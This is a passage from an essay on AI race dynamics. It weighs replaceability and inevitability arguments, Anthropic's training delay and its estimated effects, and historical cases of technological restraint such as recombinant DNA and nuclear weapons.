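The same problem appears in a simpler case with invented numbers. Two companies each decide whether to be careful or to rush. Each values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both are careful, 10 per cent if one rushes and 15 per cent if both do. A company that rushes alone wins 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each wins half the time.

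A company that rushes against a careful rival therefore has an expected result of 0.90 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 0.86. The table gives one company's expected result in each case.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| It rushes | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. But if both rush, each gets 0.64 instead of the 0.71 it would get if neither did, and the chance of catastrophe triples.

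Now suppose each company values a safe win by its rival at 0.95.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| It rushes | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Care is now the better choice in both columns, though the technology and the risks are the same. The better choice changes when a company values its rival's safe win at about 0.87. OpenAI's Charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it. That promise mattered because a company that expects to share in its rival's success has less reason to take risks to beat it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend similar remedies, including joint projects and mergers.

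Most people have no stake in which company wins. Even if one company is rushing, they would still want the other to be careful, because that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 10. In this example, the company rushes because it wants to win, and the public gains nothing from it.

A developer could object that the example leaves out the main argument for continuing, which is that the danger may depend on who wins, so a careful company could protect everyone by beating a careless one. That might be true, but the company would have to show that it is safer than its rivals and that its entry into the race doesn't make them more dangerous.

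### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover illustrated it with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused.

If this excuse works for the scientist, it also seems to work for a hired killer or a torturer, since someone else would usually take the job. Yet the excuse is hard to dismiss for anyone who, like Glover, judges actions by their consequences. He therefore mostly attacks the claim that the scientist's choice makes no difference.

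A scientist's refusal to do weapons work can make a difference even if the employer fills the post the next day. The scientist can do more useful research elsewhere and campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite, and the refusal may make colleagues think less of such work. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had similar effects. The company could presumably replace him on pre-training, but a day later its head of alignment science publicly agreed with his warning.

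Glover also describes *spirals*, in which each person's choice influences the next person's. When people start to sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A company that drops a safeguard may similarly give its rivals a reason to drop theirs. If it does, it can't assume that they would have dropped them anyway.

Glover has a separate answer for people who say their contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes he has harmed nobody, although the village goes hungry again. Glover says each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that speeds up a race by a few weeks is responsible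 for its share of the added danger, even if nobody could detect the effect of those weeks on the outcome.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, raises a point about fairness that Glover may have dismissed too quickly. He thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip voting in an election whose result is certain. Someone who cares about fairness could answer that not doing one's part is wrong even if it burdens no one else. On that view, a company should bear its share of the burden of caution even when others don't.

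Some people go further and refuse to take part in wrongdoing, whatever the result. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by the principle but rejects it, because they can avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer as a result. This objection is strong when everyone's life is at stake. If Anthropic's presence really made extinction less likely, most people would want it to carry on, even if that meant taking part in wrongdoing.

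### When does replaceability work as an excuse?

The philosopher William MacAskill defends a form of the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. He counts harm the same way, so an engineer at an oil company makes the climate worse only if more carbon dioxide enters the air than if someone else had the job. If she gives most of her salary to good causes, taking the job may be the better choice.

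MacAskill doesn't extend this defence to hired killers or concentration camp guards. It is strongest when the person does no more harm than a replacement would, or causes the harm only as a side effect of achieving a much greater good. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

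This defence fits a frontier developer badly. The oil company has a fixed number of engineering jobs, so whoever takes one keeps someone else out. A new AI company adds a competitor, hires more people and raises more money, rather than taking the place of a more careless company. It also has to do the harmful work extremely well to stay at the frontier, unlike Schindler, who did his badly on purpose.

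The argument is stronger for an individual employee, who does take a job that someone else would otherwise fill. A safety-minded researcher who joins a laboratory may well do less harm than that person would have. MacAskill acknowledges that colleagues can gradually corrupt such a researcher, and suggests making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Companies make these commitments too, but Anthropic's experience with its pledge to pause shows that embarrassment may not be enough to make companies keep them.

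Fear of a worse rival can justify dangerous work, but its results can outlast the threat. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* discusses Leo Szilard, a physicist who pushed for research on an atomic bomb from 1935 until the Manhattan Project began. An inventor may have good reason to design a weapon against an aggressor, but other people can use the design for unjustifiable ends after the threat has passed. The methods AI companies develop also spread, and a company cannot take them back if its reason for racing turns out to have been mistaken.

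### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic has the most developed answer to these objections. Amodei says a careful company can make the whole industry safer by setting an example and giving its rivals a reason to follow. He calls this a "race to the top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The mechanism Amodei describes works mostly through recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says after a few candidates do so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media. This would be one of Glover's spirals, but in a good direction.

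Amodei's account is plausible, but it supports his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Rivals' public actions are better evidence. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and at least eight other companies have since adopted similar policies. But the weaknesses SaferAI found in those policies suggest that companies can copy a safeguard's form without much of its substance.

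Anthropic promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same, as the blogger Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support for Amodei's proposal to slow the industry down. This is the clearest case of one company following another's lead. But OpenAI made its promise within weeks of the news about Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, when it had its own reasons to promise more openness.

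Companies also pressure one another to lower their standards. The company with the strongest stated commitment to leading a race to the top dropped its pledge to pause because of this pressure.

### Does joining the race speed it up?

Amodei admits that although leading the industry gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices, it also "accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and notes that a company can have some influence without being in the lead. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep part of that influence.

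Zvi complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei has in effect affirmed his commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. But a company that joins a race becomes one of the "others" that its competitors cite to justify racing.

Fear of leaving AI to one company has helped to create three more developers. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Later that year they and others founded OpenAI, partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to dominate AI. Amodei led research at OpenAI, then left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to build AI more safely. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

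Nobody can know how AI would have developed without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google might have built similar systems anyway, perhaps with less public scrutiny. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 gave Google and Meta an urgent commercial reason to speed up, so OpenAI cannot treat the current pace of the race as inevitable.

Leaders also speed up their followers by showing them what works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Chinese developers learn from published techniques, train on the outputs of American models and benefit from efficiency gains that others have tested. If those estimates are roughly right, rivals would only partly make up for a leader's restraint, because some of their progress depends on the leader's.

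RogerDearnaley, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), used a numerical example to argue for Anthropic continuing. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when another company does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

The calculation changes if Anthropic's participation makes the race more dangerous for everyone. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and the chance of success is 80 per cent if it does and 60 per cent if another developer does. The overall chance of success if it stays in is then about 67 per cent, before counting any added danger. Staying in is better than leaving only if the extra speed and pressure it causes lower that chance by less than seven percentage points. Nobody has measured either the advantage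 or the reduction. Even a 67 per cent chance of success leaves a one-in-three chance that things go badly, so this argument for staying in also implies that the race is intolerably dangerous.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay is a small test of what one company can do alone. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said this would give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if safety and security had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

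Anthropic also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and began moving more than 100 others, as Daily Sabah reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic's competitive position probably suffered less than it otherwise would have.

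Outsiders will find it hard to check any of this. The software blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway.

Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. In an investor filing on October 26, Anthropic had already disclosed that it was postponing pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, and even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical, accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the filing doesn't show how long the company would have waited anyway.

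The 14-day wait is harder to verify, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Making a model better at finding errors in its own code, for example, could improve both its safety and its capabilities. Amodei suggests an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but he hasn't said that anyone will check what staff do with a new model during the two weeks. The evaluators already working inside Anthropic could check this if they had access to the logs.

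The next question is how much difference these measures would make if Anthropic carried them out honestly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the project's latest model to study waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

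| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. His estimates for the 14-day wait assume that the wait continues throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

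A six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic is postponing only one stage of the work. Its researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models, so the next training run should start from a better position. The 14-day wait has a limited effect for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

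A short delay could still be worthwhile if it let the company prevent the theft of a dangerous model or fix a fault in its alignment, which were Anthropic's stated reasons for it. But it gives the rest of the world very little extra time. These estimates show that Anthropic restrained itself only a little. A company that stopped its capabilities research altogether would make a much larger change, so the estimates don't show that unilateral restraint is futile.

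Anthropic has at times given up more. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic remained among the leading developers, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because they already knew about the delay and index funds had to buy the stock that day. Still, Anthropic's experience makes it harder to argue that a leading company cannot survive a few months of caution.

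### How much blame does competition remove?

Competition matters to the charge of recklessness because the justification for a risk depends partly on the alternatives. Competition doesn't make the risk smaller or a company less aware of it. A developer could justify continuing if it were safer than whoever would take its place, and if this safety advantage outweighed the danger it added by speeding everyone up.

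A developer can reasonably fear that a careless rival might win. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the examples of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both remained giants of their industries. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, also think Anthropic gets too much credit because people judge AI companies against one another. A company can be more careful than its rivals and still be reckless, just as driving past a school at 90 miles an hour is reckless even if the car behind is doing 100.

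The defence that someone less careful would take their place at the frontier is weakest for the companies with the weakest safeguards. xAI and Meta can't easily use it unless they have improved a great deal since their poor grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index. They are the companies the others have in mind when they make this argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could make it more plausibly, but each would still need evidence that its presence makes the world safer. Anthropic has offered the most evidence so far, but even its case depends on an effect on its rivals that nobody has measured.

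In the example with two companies, a firm that rushes because its rival is already rushing raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 per cent, which adds about 410 million expected deaths. The rival's behaviour does not excuse the firm for this increase, because it would not have occurred if the firm had not rushed.

The case is harder if one company's rush is enough to raise the risk all the way to 15 per cent. If both rush, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would not have lowered the risk. If that were a complete excuse, neither company would be to blame for tripling the danger. It is more sensible to hold them jointly responsible, since together they could have prevented the increase.

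For the same reason, the leading developers cannot use the replaceability argument as a group. Each can point to the others, but together they can point only to companies further behind or to other countries. They could also offer to slow down if their rivals do the same, and ask governments to hold everyone to the agreement. A company that races only because it fears being left behind should welcome a rule that binds its competitors too. If it opposes any such rule, competition is probably not its only reason for racing.

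## Is AGI inevitable?

Some defenders of the AI companies do more than blame competitors. They say AGI will arrive whatever anyone decides, which would leave nobody to blame for it. "Inevitable" can mean at least four things here:

- AGI is physically possible.
- Someone will build it eventually.
- It will come soon.
- Nobody's choices can change when it comes or what it is like.

Few scientists dispute that AGI is physically possible. A human brain does intellectual work on about 20 watts, and no known law of physics limits that ability to living tissue. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI", which she says does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or on the way. If she is right, a prediction about "AI" may be too vague to be true or false. Defining AGI by the work a system can do, as OpenAI's Charter does, avoids most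 of this problem.

It has also become hard to deny that AGI could come soon. OpenAI's president thinks it arrived in September 2026. If he is right, it is too late to prevent AGI, and the important question now is whether superintelligence is inevitable. Most of the arguments are the same for AGI and superintelligence.

Someone will probably build AGI eventually, and that prediction is almost impossible to refute because its supporters can always ask for more time. If there were only a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody would build it, the chance would be 63 per cent over a century and more than 99 per cent over 500 years. But this is very little help in deciding what anyone should do in the next ten years. Developers can use inevitability as an excuse only if nobody's choices make a difference, and there is less evidence for that claim than for the prediction itself.

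### Why technologies seem to arrive on schedule

In 2019 Sam Altman told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in his newsletter, Obsolete, as typical of Silicon Valley, and notes that Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer. Taken literally, the remark is false, because people don't always use the technology they are able to build. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but no airline has flown a supersonic airliner since 2003. An argument that AGI is inevitable therefore has to explain why people would build AGI in particular.

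The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, try to do this. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but it will still reach the valley floor. This is a strong form of *technological determinism*, the view that technologies arrive when they become possible, whatever anyone decides. (Historians also use the term for the view that technology shapes society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces that debate to Karl Marx, who linked the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists.)

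Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science. Barnett and colleagues suggest that AI follows this pattern. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

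These cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely matters. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. The cases are much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone able to build something holds back, since nobody was trying to prevent aluminium smelting.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and monumental stone buildings. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that a person can push a wheelbarrow. Wheeled transport reached Mexico only after the Spanish arrived, and a delay of centuries is a large exception to a theory that technologies appear in roughly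 the same order everywhere.

### Competition and falling costs

Allan Dafoe studied technological determinism as an academic before he joined Google DeepMind, where he became director of frontier safety and governance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls an old argument against determinism, which holds that technology merely opens a door, and adds that it is "military economic competition that forces us through". Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group gains an advantage from it. The others must then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

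This process can spread a technology that makes most people worse off. Dafoe gives the example of farming societies, which displaced others even though farming seems to have harmed the health and welfare of the typical person for thousands of years.

Many sociologists and historians reject determinism because, when they study an invention closely, they find people arguing, changing their minds and going down dead ends. The bicycle, for example, could have looked different. Determinists and their critics can both be right, because they are looking at different scales. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the electric motors in household refrigerators, which could have run on gas, to the electricity industry's influence. People would probably have got refrigerators either way, but the industry helped decide which kind.

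The dispute over AGI is partly about which of these it resembles. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is like refrigeration itself, while their critics think autonomy is more like the choice of motor. Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous systems to outcompete tools that need a worker, because a worker with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers.

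Falling costs make restraint harder to maintain. If training a dangerous system costs $1 billion today, and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds every year, then in five years it would cost about $4 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. But costs fall quickly because chipmakers and frontier developers spend heavily on better hardware and methods. If they held back, costs would fall more slowly for everyone else.

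Dafoe's theory is limited when applied to AGI because competition favours technologies that help whoever adopts them, and a system that escapes its owner's control does not help its owner. Competitive pressure could still produce such a system, but only if developers misjudged it or accepted the risk for the chance of winning.

The pressure may also change. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* argues that Mechanize's founders ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Cooperation has improved before. No government in 1850 could inspect another's weapons factories, but an international agency has existed since 1957 to check what countries do with nuclear material.

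### How often do people decline to build things?

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines, such as one that spreads caviar on roads, would have no value to their makers, so nobody builds them and no treaty is needed to prevent it. She thinks superintelligence belongs in the same category if it would probably kill everyone, including its makers.

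This argument works well for a developer who is convinced of the danger, but less well for one who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 90 per cent chance of enormous wealth. Unlike the caviar machine, AI also makes money at every stage before the dangerous one.

Grace therefore turns to valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without opposition, inventors can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that people overestimate economic forces, often treating any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited.

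The founders of Mechanize could accept all of this, because they make an exception for technologies that do not offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Vaccines, for example, save lives but do not let one country conquer another. Drago objects that this exception makes their theory unfalsifiable, since they can say that any technology people gave up was not decisive enough. He is right unless they say beforehand which technologies count. They do say that AI counts, so a long voluntary halt to AI development would prove them wrong.

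In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, surveys inventions that people abandoned, delayed or never built. Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. For centuries, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

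Not all of Maas's examples show that people can resist a useful technology. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but heavy batteries and short range surely mattered too. He also cites the firearms ban under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, which he says lasted 250 years. Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners for most of that time. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed quickly, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

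### Five attempts at restraint

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer-causing genes. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which required stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

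Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, though a team in San Francisco later used a piece of bacterial DNA before the authorities had certified it. The moratorium lasted only seven months, and by 1982 a drug company was selling human insulin made by bacteria. Biologists had stopped at one of the most exciting moments in their field to agree on safeguards, then carried on. But most of them worked at universities and depended on public grants, so the government could easily enforce the rules, whereas frontier AI companies depend on investors and customers.

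**Human cloning and gene editing.** After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. Nearly 30 years later, there is still no credible evidence that anyone has done it. A company called Clonaid claimed to have produced a cloned baby in 2002 but never offered proof. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made heritable edits to the embryos of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace points out that countries have held back from genetic enhancement without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive.

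Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades to produce benefits. A cloned genius would need about 20 years to grow up, while a copy of an AI model can start work the same day. The restraint on gene editing may not last, since American start-ups have raised money to research embryo editing.

Nuclear construction in the United States slowed without a ban, as regulators added requirements, opponents went to court, costs rose, and electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. Power companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Germany made a political decision to give up nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. France and China kept building reactors, so the world as a whole never stopped building them.

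Barnett and colleagues say this kind of restraint is easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric power can do the same job. Drago draws a different lesson from energy, which is that people can steer technology by developing a substitute. Governments and investors supported renewable power for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it is now often the cheaper choice. AI tools might similarly weaken the case for AGI if they delivered most of its benefits.

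**Biological weapons.** President Nixon ended the US offensive programme in 1969, and an international ban took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then secretly broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

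The treaty had no inspectors, so its members relied largely on trust. Most countries seem to have complied, but germs are poor battlefield weapons, because they act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. Governments would find it much harder to give up advanced AI, which could help with planning, intelligence and cyberattacks. They could also disguise military AI work as civilian research.

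**Nuclear weapons.** The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish nuclear research that might help Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway in 1939. By 1940, Szilard and others had persuaded journals to hold back sensitive papers, while recording who had made each discovery so that the scientists could get credit later. This restricted the sharing of knowledge, but governments still used it to build weapons. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in 1949.

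Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than many people expected in the 1950s. Nine countries have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

It is less comforting as a guide to AGI, because a single developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 35 countries each had an independent 75 per cent chance of abandoning a programme, most would give up, but the chance that all 35 would is only about one in 24,000. Real decisions are not independent, since countries often hold back because others do or because an ally promises to protect them. Even so, restraint by most developers would not be enough if the rest could build the dangerous system.

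The five technologies differ from frontier AI in ways that partly offset one another.

| Technology | Cost | Secrecy | Military value | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Easy to hide in a laboratory | Little at first | Easy for trained biologists |
| Cloning or editing people | Fairly low | Possible for a time | Very little | Needs specialist skill |
| Nuclear power | Billions per station | Almost impossible | Small, apart from its link to weapons | Slow and expensive |
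| Biological weapons | Moderate | Easy to disguise as civilian work | Limited and unpredictable | Fairly easy with the right organism |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Difficult | Very high | Slow, because the material is scarce |
| Frontier AI | Billions to develop, little to copy | Data centres are visible, but their work is not | Potentially very high | Almost instant with a model's weights |

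The most worrying difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI may have the same military value but be as easy to copy as a file. The most hopeful similarity is that, for now, developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train a frontier model, just as a country needs scarce material to make a bomb.

Maas does not think history shows that restraint on AI would be easy. He says restraint has been easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to success, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions weak or absent for AI. Public dislike has since become more plausible, but AI has also become far more profitable.

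### The technologies nobody remembers

The record of technological restraint is hard to judge because people remember inventions better than decisions not to invent. Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, but few know about the radiological weapon called death dust. Later generations may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if its developers stopped for other reasons.

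Suppose engineers seriously propose 100 technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. If historians know about 90 per cent of those built but only 10 per cent of those abandoned, the record will contain 54 built technologies and four abandoned ones. The abandonment rate will appear to be 7 per cent when it is really 40 per cent. The same bias affects the evidence from simultaneous invention, because it includes only discoveries that someone made.

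*No True Scotland*, a later essay by Maas, gives a physical example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning repeatedly burned them down, so they are much less famous than Rome's stone monuments. Maas also warns that if we count only societies with certain inventions as proper civilisations, it becomes true by definition that every civilisation developed those inventions.

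A list of abandoned projects can mislead in the other direction. Maas had at one stage collected about 160 candidate cases, but he cautioned that many needed much more investigation. Some may have been bad ideas that engineers were right to drop. We also can't calculate how often projects are abandoned without knowing how many comparable ones went ahead. The list therefore shows that people sometimes give up promising technologies, but it doesn't establish that they usually can.

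### What if AGI is coming anyway?

Even if someone is certain to build AGI within the next 50 years, people could still influence whether it arrives in two years or twenty, what safeguards its developers have by then, and who controls it. Each of these could affect how many people survive, so inevitability would not excuse a company for developing AGI recklessly.

Cars were about as inevitable as any invention, since engineers in several countries were working on them at once. Yet in the United States, deaths per mile driven have fallen by about three quarters since the mid-1960s, as governments and manufacturers introduced seat belts, better roads and stronger car bodies. With AGI, the most important safeguards may have to be in place before the first serious accident.

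Drago calls for developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, an approach researchers call *differential technological development*. He points out that nobody has to invent bigger arrows before inventing bigger shields. For AI, this could mean finding reliable ways to monitor agents before giving them more autonomy. The approach requires only that people can change the order of inventions, even if they cannot prevent any of them.

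*Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. Dafoe also thinks people have plenty of choice. He advises them to work where they can have a lasting effect, rather than where competition will cancel out their efforts. He also says that history's pivotal moments often depend on the ideas and character of a few individuals, which is partly why he went to work at DeepMind. On his account, leaders of AI companies have more freedom than most people to change what happens.

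Even Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. They say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. So they need a separate reason for going faster, and they argue that it would bring medical cures and material abundance sooner. But they do not discuss the risk of people losing control of the AI systems. If that risk is substantial and extra time would reduce it, their argument for speed fails even if they are right about inevitability.

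Inevitability would also reduce the benefits a developer can claim. If AGI would arrive in 2031 without a certain company and in 2030 with it, the company brings AGI's medical benefits forward by one year. It cannot justify the danger by counting everything AGI will ever do for medicine while also excusing the danger because someone else would have built AGI anyway.

### Does believing it help to make it true?

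The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Belief that AGI is coming could help bring it about in the same way. Investors fund it because they expect it to succeed, researchers join because they don't want to miss it, and governments hesitate to restrict something they think they cannot stop.

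Whether it matters that developers believe AGI is inevitable depends on what they want. If each company would rather race even when its rivals hold back, changing its expectations will not stop it. But if each would prefer that everyone hold back, and races only because it expects the others to, then a shared expectation of either a race or restraint would be self-fulfilling.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". Some people gain from spreading the belief that AGI is inevitable. Drago notes that AI companies have plenty of money but too few talented researchers, and that Mechanize's founders end their essay by inviting readers to apply for a job and help "accelerate the inevitable". He thinks people who really believed in inevitability would not need to recruit. That is slightly unfair, since the founders say that the outcome is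 fixed but its date is not. Still, a researcher who accepts their argument may stop asking whether the work should be done at all.

Rejecting the belief that AGI is inevitable would not be enough to slow AI down. The signatories of a statement published by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark want industry and governments to have the option to buy time, but they say the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier. People who wrongly believed that AGI was easy to stop might also fail to prepare for it.

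The atomic bomb shows how much a mistaken belief about a rival can matter. Szilard and other scientists urged the United States to build one mainly because they feared a German bomb. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war and scaled back its support. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this only in late 1944, when the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had no bomb. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested their bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Somebody would very likely have built nuclear weapons eventually, but the United States had them by 1945 partly because people had been sure that Germany was about to build them.

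## Could development be slowed, and would that make it safer?

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said publicly that AI development should slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. An executive who believes development should slow down but continues at full speed has to explain why slowing down is impossible or would not help.

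### From pacing to prohibition

*Pacing* means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A *pause* means temporarily stopping the training of AI systems above some level of capability. Other proposals would ban the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The table lists the proposals from mildest to strictest.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the limit would end |
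|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow down | Not applicable |
| Amodei's principles for legislation, November 2026 | Models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities; using a new model to build the next one for 60 to 90 days | Model by model |
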